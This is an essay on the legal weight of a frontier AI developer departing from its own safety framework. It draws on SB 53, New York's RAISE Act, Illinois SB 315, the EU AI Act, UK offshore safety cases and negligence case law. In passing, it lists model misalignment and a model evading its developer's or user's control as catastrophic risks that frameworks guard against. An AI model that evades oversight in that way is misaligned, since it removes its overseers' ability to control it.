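# When an AI developer departs from its own published safety framework: does the departure prove a breach of duty?

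## What safety frameworks promise and what it means to breach a duty

A safety framework is an AI developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what protections it will add if it finds them, and when it will stop. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents and can rewrite them, but parts of them read like rules, with conditions and consequences. Critics have more than once accused a company of breaking its own framework.

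Even if the critics are right about the facts, a company that departed from its safety framework did not necessarily breach a legal duty. People owe legal duties to others, but they are mostly free to drop rules they set for themselves. Whether an AI developer has the same freedom depends partly on what these documents contain and partly on how courts decide that someone was careless.

### Where the frameworks came from

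METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic defined a series of capability levels, set the safeguards each would require, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023.

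At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies, including firms from the US, China and the United Arab Emirates (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*). According to the law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

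By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had signed, and twelve in total had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight signatories therefore had no published framework to depart from.

Lawmakers have since begun to build on these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Partly as a result, one company may now have two relevant documents, so anyone who alleges a departure must first specify which one. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also handles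 statutory requirements in separate compliance frameworks.

### How a framework is built

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, begins with three categories of ability that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI includes a category only if it could lead to "severe" harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Other developers chose different categories. METR found that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), while Cohere concentrated on more everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

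Within each category, OpenAI defined capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its obligations change. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI will not deploy it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during its development.

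OpenAI's entry for Critical cybersecurity ability is an example of an if-then commitment. If a model equipped with tools can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. (A second, alternative trigger concerns novel attack strategies.) This is about as precise as such commitments get, but it still leaves room for argument, because the halt lasts until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which is a smaller task than building them. Elsewhere, however, the framework also requires effective safeguards during development.

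In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and that it was pausing any internal activities with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and it later released Astra with stronger protections.

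OpenAI defines sufficient safeguards more loosely than it defines thresholds. It distinguishes protections against malicious users, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring how people use it, from protections against a misaligned model, such as restricting what the model can do without oversight. It also includes security controls against theft. OpenAI gives many examples but warns readers not to treat them as "a definitive checklist". So if the framework is binding at all, it mostly binds OpenAI to reach a result, and the listed steps are optional. This makes a departure harder to spot than if the framework required a particular test or safeguard.

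OpenAI and Anthropic each find the facts and decide whether the rules in their own frameworks apply. OpenAI fixes in advance the test scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but a high score does not settle the question. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores alongside other evidence, using what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. A court would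 not have to defer to either company's findings or decisions, but an outsider who wants to prove a departure starts without most of the evidence.

The clauses on exceptions and amendment matter at least as much as the thresholds. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It must also judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under that clause, it would appear to retreat from its framework but would be complying with it.

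Anthropic has gone further in separating what it promises from what it hopes for. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Since February 2026, the company has separated the protections it plans for itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It undertakes either to keep to the descriptions of its protections in its periodic risk reports or to track and report noteworthy deviations. On the face of it, therefore, a deviation that Anthropic tracks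 and reports does not depart from the policy.

Developers also revise these frameworks. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, but only eight include conditions for halting development. A departure means conduct that did not match the version in force at the time, so a company that first revises its framework to allow the conduct has not departed from it, though the revision may still be open to criticism.

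### Duty, breach, causation and harm

In the United States and other common-law countries, a person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a *duty* of care, that the defendant committed a *breach* by taking less care than the duty required, that the breach was a *cause* of the injury, and that there was *harm*, meaning an actual injury or loss. Causation usually requires that the injury would not have occurred without the breach and was the kind of injury that made the conduct risky. The claim fails if any of these four elements is missing. For AI developers, the law on duty is partly unsettled, especially when a stranger misuses a model to injure someone who never dealt with the company.

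The usual standard for breach is reasonable care: the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken in the circumstances. It is an outside standard. A defendant who sincerely did its best can fall short of it, and a defendant who ignored its own plans can meet it. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is careless when

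B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Courts seldom do the sum, but it makes the logic plain. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $20 million and would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected saving is $100 million, so skipping the month is careless even if the framework never mentioned it. If the month would cut the chance by only one in a hundred thousand, the expected saving is $1 million, and skipping it is reasonable even if the framework required it. There is no term in the inequality for what the developer promised.

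Nobody can estimate P, the probability of harm, with much confidence for a frontier AI model. That is one reason to look at safety frameworks. A framework records which precautions the developer, with better information than anyone else, thought the danger warranted.

How much such a record can prove depends on its legal role, and a small real case helps distinguish the possible roles. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval set by its first policy had ended. It explained that the delay let its teams get better at drawing out the model's full abilities, which improved the tests. No one was hurt and no one sued, but suppose a court had to decide whether the delay was a breach of duty.

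If missing the deadline were itself a breach, Anthropic's lateness would settle the question, and its reasons could matter only to the penalty. If lateness raised a *presumption* of breach, the court would assume Anthropic had been careless until it gave a good enough explanation, and better tests might well be one. California courts treat the violation of a safety statute in roughly this way. They presume negligence when the violation caused the kind of injury that lawmakers wanted to prevent, to the kind of person they wanted to protect. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. If lateness were only *evidence* of breach, the jury would consider it with everything else and could give it a lot of weight or none, and the person suing would still have the burden of proof.

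Even the strictest of these settles only whether there was a breach. Someone who wants damages must still show that the three days caused an injury. A regulator enforcing a statute often does not have to show this, so it matters who brings the case.

There are four broad views on what a departure from a framework proves. The first is that the departure is itself the breach, at least where a statute obliges a developer to comply with its own framework. The second treats the departure as evidence of negligence, because it bears on what the developer knew about a danger and which precautions it considered feasible. The third is that a developer's own rules are the wrong measure of care, since the standard is set outside the firm, and a firm that promised more than reasonable care is not careless for delivering only reasonable care. The fourth is that the wrong lies in the broken promise, because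 the developer misled the public about what it would do, whether or not it was careless. More than one of these views can apply to the same departure, which could violate a statute and mislead customers without being negligent.

### Why the question matters most before anything has gone wrong

After an accident, investigators can reconstruct what failed and ask whether the skipped precaution would have prevented the accident. If the precaution would have made no difference, a negligence claim based on the departure fails for lack of causation, and nobody has to decide in the abstract how much the departure mattered.

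Before an accident, an ordinary negligence claim for damages cannot begin, because there is no injury. Yet this is when a judgment about the departure would be most useful, since the frameworks concern events that could kill thousands of people. A regulator, a board member or an employee deciding whether to object has little to go on beyond the departure itself and the company's explanation of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that evidence for AI policy should include prediction, modelling and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. That is a good reason not to dismiss a departure merely because nothing has happened yet, but it does not establish how much weight the departure should get.

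When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four shortfalls, including the late evaluations, and judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of a three-day delay. Another shortfall was that some evaluations omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Omitting them can make a model look weaker than it is, and if it wrongly tests below the threshold, none of the promised safeguards apply. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. It may well have been right, but there was no accident against which outsiders could check that judgment.

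## The view that a departure is itself the breach: laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

A statute can make a departure unlawful before anyone gets hurt, so it can cover departures that an ordinary negligence claim cannot. If the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the state has to prove what the framework required and what the company did. It does not have to prove that the model was dangerous, that anyone was harmed, or that a more careful company would have behaved differently.

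Under such a statute, a delay like Anthropic's three-day one in 2024 would be a violation whatever the reason, though the state might decide not to sue if the reason was good.

There are decent reasons for this approach, though it sounds harsh. The developer wrote the rule, so it cannot object that the rule took it by surprise or that some official invented it without understanding the technology. The developer can also change the rule, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. A company that thinks a test is pointless can therefore drop it lawfully and openly, where critics can argue back, but it may not keep the test on its website and skip it in practice. A strict rule also spares the court from having to decide how likely the untested model was to cause a disaster, which nobody can do with much confidence. It is usually far easier to determine whether a test took place.

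### Who needs a framework, and what goes in it

California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The enacted text, held in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

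Under SB 53, only large developers need a framework. Smaller ones must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore these duties.

The framework must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for "severe" harm.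 A company that relied on a voluntary document with such a high bar could miss risks that California's law covers, which is one practical reason to write a separate compliance framework.

The developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, and the risks of using its own models internally. The legislature set no minimum for any of them. According to *SB 53* (2025), a September staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only had to describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could address outside assessors by stating that it uses none.

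California's law therefore requires companies to comply with frameworks whose content they write almost entirely themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes this as a deliberate bargain in which California trusts the companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own practices and relies on government to verify their claims. The report still lists how much detail to require among the choices California has to make.

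### The duty to comply, and what good faith excuses

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A developer implements a rule about reviewing risky models when it sets up a review committee and a procedure for using it, but complies only when it sends each risky model to the committee. Because the law requires compliance too, a developer accused of skipping one review can't defend itself by pointing to a working system that catches most cases, as it could if the duty were only to implement.

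The duty applies to the document that the developer publishes under the statute. If the developer also has a more ambitious voluntary policy, departing from that policy violates this clause only if the statutory framework contains the same promise.

SB 53 separately prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

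That exception does not cover the duty to comply. It begins with the words "This subdivision", and that subdivision contains only the ban on false statements; the duty to comply is in a different one. Suppose a framework calls for outside experts to test each new model for biological risk, but nobody sends them the model because of a mix-up between two teams. The company then reports that it followed its framework. If the people who wrote the report honestly and reasonably believed that, the exception protects the statement, but the company still violated the law by missing the test. A developer that deliberately skipped the test and said so publicly would also have failed to comply, even though it told no lie.

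Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, asked lawmakers to focus enforcement on "material failures to comply" and to give companies at least 60 days to fix a violation. The enacted text contains neither limit. Because legislators included "materially" in the ban on false statements but not in the duty to comply, a developer would have trouble persuading a court to read it into that duty. The developer would do better to argue that the penalty for a trivial departure should be very small, since the amount depends on severity, or to persuade the state not to bring the case.

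### Changing the framework

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

During the 30 days allowed for publishing a change, the public may be reading a framework that the developer has stopped following. Suppose a developer decides on 1 June to drop a test, releases a model without running it on 5 June, and publishes its revised framework on 30 June. The developer would argue that it had changed its framework before the release and published the change in time. The state could answer that a company has to comply with its published framework, which until 30 June was the old one. SB 53 does not settle when a modification takes effect, and both readings seem arguable. But if the company's records showed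 that it made the decision on 10 June, after the release, the developer would lose on either reading.

The framework must also cover how the developer revisits and updates it. If a company has promised that its board will approve any change, and managers make one without asking the board, that change is itself a departure from the framework.

### What a violation costs

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An injured person might still try to use the violation in a private negligence suit.

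The maximum penalty depends on how a court would count violations. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to have every deployed model tested for biological risk by an outside party each quarter, then skip the test for three models over two quarters. The maximum would be $1 million if the violation is the single decision to stop testing, and $6 million if each missed test is a violation. If each day that each model went without its test is a violation, there would be about 540 violations and a maximum of about $540 million. Each published report in which the developer wrongly claimed the tests had taken place could count as another violation.

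SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. Counting each missed test seems the most natural reading, since the framework required each one. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps the state. But counting by the day would make the maximum penalty larger than the annual revenue of a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a court would probably try hard to avoid that.

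For that smallest covered developer, one violation costs at most 0.2% of annual revenue and six cost at most 1.2%, which is unpleasant but bearable. The leading companies are far larger. In February 2026 Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion, an old figure for a company growing so quickly. At that rate, a $1 million fine is about 0.007% of a year's revenue, or less than forty minutes' worth, and the fines for all six missed tests would total less than four hours' worth. If the tests would have delayed a profitable release by even a day, the company might come out ahead by skipping them and paying the fines. The fines alone can hardly keep a developer of that size to its framework, so any deterrence has to come mostly from publicity and any other claims that follow, for example under California's consumer-protection law.

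SB 53 makes violations somewhat easier to discover. It bars a developer from retaliating against an employee responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks who reports a violation of the act to the Attorney General. This covers reports of a departure from the framework, which is now a violation. Such reports were less certain to be protected before SB 53, because whistleblower protection often depends on a violation of law, and the California Report on Frontier AI Policy had pointed out that releasing a model in breach of a company's safety policy might break no existing law. The legislature removed contractors, including outside testers and auditors, from the new protection in the final amendments.

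### What the legislature cut

The duty to comply was added to the bill late. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as it stood in July 2025. The bill then required large developers to "write, implement" and publish a safety protocol, which they had to describe in "specific detail". The committee's summary included no duty to comply, and the bill did not yet specify the size of the penalty. The committee proposed annual outside audits to check whether companies were following their own protocols. These would begin in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

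By September the legislators had taken the audits back out. They had also dropped penalty tiers based on the seriousness of the violation, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and added the good-faith exception for statements. The enacted law no longer requires "specific detail", but it still requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks.

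Lawmakers made it plainly unlawful for a developer to depart from its framework, but they also let the developer put less into the framework and removed the outsider who would have checked its compliance.

The bigger retreat had come a year earlier, in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because this standard was independent of a developer's own plans, a developer could have violated it while following those plans exactly. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model whose computing cost $100 million, the penalty for a first offence could have reached $10 million. The trade groups nevertheless described SB 53's $1 million maximum as "excessive" for what might be a paperwork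 error. Their objection had some merit as a criticism of the drafting, since the same clause covers a missing heading and a missing bioweapons test, though the court can distinguish between them when it sets the amount.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy the Californian duty almost word for word. Both require large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The European Union reaches a related result in a different way.

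| Law | When the duty applies | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
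| EU, AI Act | General safety duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's bill was at first tougher than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law close to California's.

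The remaining differences are small but useful to an enforcer. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten topics, which gives the state an argument against an empty framework even before any departure. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It expressly creates no private right to sue. A developer that fails to file a required ownership disclosure statement pays $1,000 *per day*. Because the legislators set a daily penalty there but not for departures, a New York court would probably not count departures by the day. A California court might find the comparison helpful but would not have to follow it.

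Illinois has restored the independent audit requirement that California removed. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that its annual independent audit has no counterpart in California or New York. The audits begin in 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted documents, and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must also describe and explain any material deviations, giving the rationale for each. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

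This gives the state a realistic way to learn about departures, which California mostly lacks, and puts the company's reasons on the record next to the departure. Those reasons are no defence, because the Illinois duty to comply, like California's, makes no exception for them. But the auditor will look for *material* deviations and *substantial* compliance, so many small departures may never reach the Attorney General, even though the statute forbids them.

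### Could federal law sweep the state duties away?

Congress can override state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a company working for the federal government, if accused of non-compliance, might sometimes have a defense that its competitors lack.

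On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not repeal those laws. New York amended its RAISE Act three months later and Illinois passed a new law, adding to what Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork" (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

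In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would override state AI laws, place AI companies under a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains in force and the duties in New York and Illinois are still scheduled to begin.

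The Senate draft would move enforcement to Washington, and it could also change what counts as a breach. A duty of care requires a company to behave reasonably. If that duty replaced the state duties, and Congress added no duty to comply with a framework, a departure would no longer be a breach in itself. Someone would again have to argue that the departure was unreasonable.

### The European Union's indirect route

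The EU's AI Act puts general duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, rather than requiring them to follow their own frameworks. By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate what the act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

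The act's link to frameworks is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter commits to writing a framework, implementing it and keeping it up to date. It gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy, reviews its own adherence at least once a year, and records any non-adherence and the reasons for it. A provider that signs can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties under the act, while one that does not sign has to show this in some other way.

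A signatory that departs from its framework has therefore broken a commitment under the code, but that does not by itself prove that it infringed the AI Act. The signatory could reply that it still assessed and mitigated the risk properly, in a different way than it had planned, and the Commission would have to consider that reply on its merits. The Commission can fine a provider for an infringement only if it also finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which California's Attorney General does not have to prove.

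So a departure is harder to penalize in the EU than in California, but the maximum penalty is much larger. For a company with $14 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $420 million, or 420 times California's maximum for one violation.

### When a regulator reads the document first

Britain's offshore oil and gas operators have been required to follow their own safety documents for more than thirty years. In 1988 a fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator produce a *safety case*, a document that identifies an installation's major hazards and shows how the operator controls them. Regulations followed in 1992, and the current version dates from 2015.

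An operator writes its own safety case, much as an AI developer writes its own framework, but it may not run the installation until the regulator has examined and accepted the safety case. Any material revision also needs the regulator's acceptance. Once the safety case is accepted, the operator must follow the procedures and arrangements in it that affect health and safety. Failing to do so is a criminal offence punishable by an unlimited fine.

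An outsider can infer more from a departure when a regulator has examined the safety case. Someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the operator's profits has judged that the arrangements in it would control the risks as the law requires. Acceptance does not guarantee that the platform is safe, but an operator that ignores an accepted procedure has dropped something an independent expert thought good enough to rely on. In California, only the developer has to think its framework adequate.

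British law also gives an operator a defence if it can prove that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety in the circumstances, and that there was no time to revise the safety case. A crew that abandons the written procedure because following it would trap people near a fire has not committed an offence. SB 53 has no equivalent. If a developer found during an emergency that its framework required something dangerous, it would have to either violate the framework or amend it on the spot, and then hope that the Attorney General would use reasonable discretion. SB 53 therefore leaves less room for justified exceptions to an untested document than British law leaves for one that a regulator has vetted, which is the reverse of what one would expect.

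### What the violation leaves unproved

A violation of SB 53 breaches a statutory duty, but it does not prove that the developer behaved unreasonably, because nobody checked the framework against the standard of reasonable care before it became binding.

If one developer promises five independent tests of each new model and runs four, while another promises one and runs it, only the first has violated the statute, even though it did four times as much testing. The Attorney General can win without establishing whether the fifth test was the one that mattered or whether four were already more than any sensible company would have run.

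A defender of the strict view could reply that obeying the law is part of behaving reasonably, so a company that breaks the law has been unreasonable almost by definition. That argument works better for statutes in which legislators chose the precaution, as they do when they set a speed limit by judging how fast it is safe to drive. In SB 53, legislators did not judge how many tests a model needs. They decided that a developer should keep to its published rules or change them openly. A company that quietly departs from its rules commits a real wrong, and the state has good reason to punish it without waiting for a disaster, but that wrong is different from carelessness.

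The legislature seems to have distinguished complying with a framework from taking due care. In its findings, it stated that SB 53 aimed to increase transparency, and added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. It also provided that the act's duties add to those under other laws and relieve nobody of them. A developer that promised a single test and ran it has therefore complied with its framework but may still have been negligent.

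## The view that a departure is evidence of negligence

SB 53 leaves open whether a developer that broke its own framework was careless. On the second view, the departure is evidence of carelessness but not conclusive proof. A jury may hear that the company did not follow its own rule, and the jury decides how much that matters. Many US states already treat the internal rules of railways and police departments this way, so courts could extend the approach to AI developers without new doctrine.

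### How a company's own rules reach the jury

In January 1962 a Los Angeles police officer, Abraham Weber, was driving to a suspected bank robbery with his lights and siren on when he collided with a car on Wilshire Boulevard. The other driver, Arthur Dillenbeck, died two days later. Several witnesses said Dillenbeck had a green light. Some put the police car's speed at 40 to 60 miles per hour, though Weber said he was doing 30. In its training bulletins, the department told officers that they were seldom justified in exceeding the usual speed for the district, and that they should slow to about 15 miles per hour when crossing a blind intersection against the signal. The trial judge would not let the jury see the bulletins, and the jurors found for the city by ten votes to two.

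The Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) and gave two reasons for admitting the bulletins. First, an employer's safety rules are evidence of what due care requires, because they reflect an "informed judgment" about which precautions are feasible without unduly hindering the work. Second, an employee who disobeys a safety rule may have been careless for that reason alone, whatever the rule requires.

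The argument from informed judgment carries over easily to safety frameworks. The argument from disobedience works if a team skips a test that the company's leaders ordered, but it works badly if the chief executive decides to skip the test, because nobody has disobeyed an instruction. The company has changed its mind, perhaps for a good reason, and the jury would have to consider that reason.

The bulletins did not replace the ordinary standard, which was still what a reasonable, prudent emergency driver would have done in the circumstances. The city could argue that a rule did not suit the occasion, or that the department had written it from "an excess of caution". The court's example of excess caution was a bulletin that told officers to assume that all other motorists were partially deaf, inattentive and likely to become confused by a siren. An officer could drive carefully without assuming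 all of that.

Courts treat custom in much the same way. Under section 13 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a departure from what others in the field usually do is evidence of negligence if it increases the risk, but the jury need not find negligence. According to the commentary, a jury may also consider a defendant's own standards, but they do not raise the standard of care. The California court thought that breaking an internal rule could be even more persuasive evidence than ignoring a custom, because the employee had also ignored an explicit instruction. Courts in other states give internal rules less weight. Florida courts have held that internal policies do not themselves set the standard of care, according to the law firm Marshall Dennehey's *Policies Alone Fall Short*. Some courts elsewhere give them even less weight.

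California's rule covers loosely worded guidance as well as strict commands. In a railway case before *Dillenbeck*, the court had approved the use as evidence of an instruction to slow down a "sufficient distance" before a crossing. Under *Dillenbeck*, the wording had to indicate specifically enough how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency. A rule that merely repeated the duty to be careful would be excluded because it would not help the jury.

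OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems would easily pass that test. It is less certain that its promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm would pass. The railway also used the word "sufficient", but it explained that the distance was meant to let the driver brake fully in an emergency.

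Two judges dissented in *Dillenbeck* because they thought the bulletins were illustrated lessons from 1949 and the majority had taken a few sentences out of context and called them rules. A developer could make the same objection if a plaintiff quoted one line from a long framework, much of which is explanation and examples. The objection has some force, but it seems better suited to persuading a jury than to keeping the document out of the trial. The majority also held that if the bulletins had lapsed, the city had to raise the point. An AI developer could easily raise it about an old framework, since it publishes its new versions.

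### What the rule shows and what the departure adds

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The developer then releases one model without the test, a criminal uses that model to make a pathogen, and the victims' families sue.

The framework would be strong evidence that the developer foresaw the danger. A company that has named a risk, set a capability threshold for it and assigned staff to look for it can hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable. A jury might still ask how specific the foresight was, because a general worry about biological weapons proves less than an internal memo about the weakness that the criminal exploited.

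Feasibility is nearly as easy to prove if outside biologists tested the developer's last three models. It is harder to prove if the developer has never run the test, because people sometimes promise things that turn out to be impossible. For example, a framework written before the model existed may call for a measurement that no longer works on it.

Published frameworks rarely give costs, however, so the families would need invoices, staffing plans and launch schedules, which they could demand from the company once the suit was under way. The same requests might reveal why the company skipped the test. A jury would treat a company that skipped it because its biologists said it no longer measured anything very differently from one that skipped it to avoid missing a launch date.

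The families would also argue that the developer must have thought the test worth the effort, or it would not have promised it. This is the weakest of these inferences, because companies also make promises to please customers or forestall regulation, and a test that seemed worthwhile in 2024 may look pointless after two years of better evidence. The inference is stronger if the developer's own safety staff still wanted the test when managers dropped it.

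Nearly all of this evidence comes from the rule and the records around it. The departure adds that the company didn't take the precaution and can't claim it never considered doing so. If a rival had skipped the same test without ever promising it, the families could still argue that the rival was careless, using the first developer's framework to show that such a test was feasible.

Another part of *Dillenbeck* may matter more for AI than the admission of the bulletins. The Supreme Court of California held that if Weber knew what was in them, for example how badly a siren carries around a corner, the jury should compare him with a reasonably prudent person who had the same knowledge. Even if he had not known, he could still have been found negligent, because the police chief had said the bulletins contained what an officer must or should know. A frontier developer knows things about its models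 that nobody else does, including unpublished test results. A jury would therefore ask what a reasonable developer with those results would have done, which may be much more than an ordinary software company would do.

### Putting numbers on a skipped safeguard

Learned Hand set out his formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. To apply it to a departure, suppose that a developer's framework requires a safeguard costing $2 million, and that the safeguard would have removed a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster causing $100 billion in harm. The expected loss is

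$100 billion × 1/10,000 = $10 million

which is five times the cost of the safeguard, so omitting it was unreasonable. If the chance was only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 million. The developer has departed from its framework just as plainly, but the omission passes.

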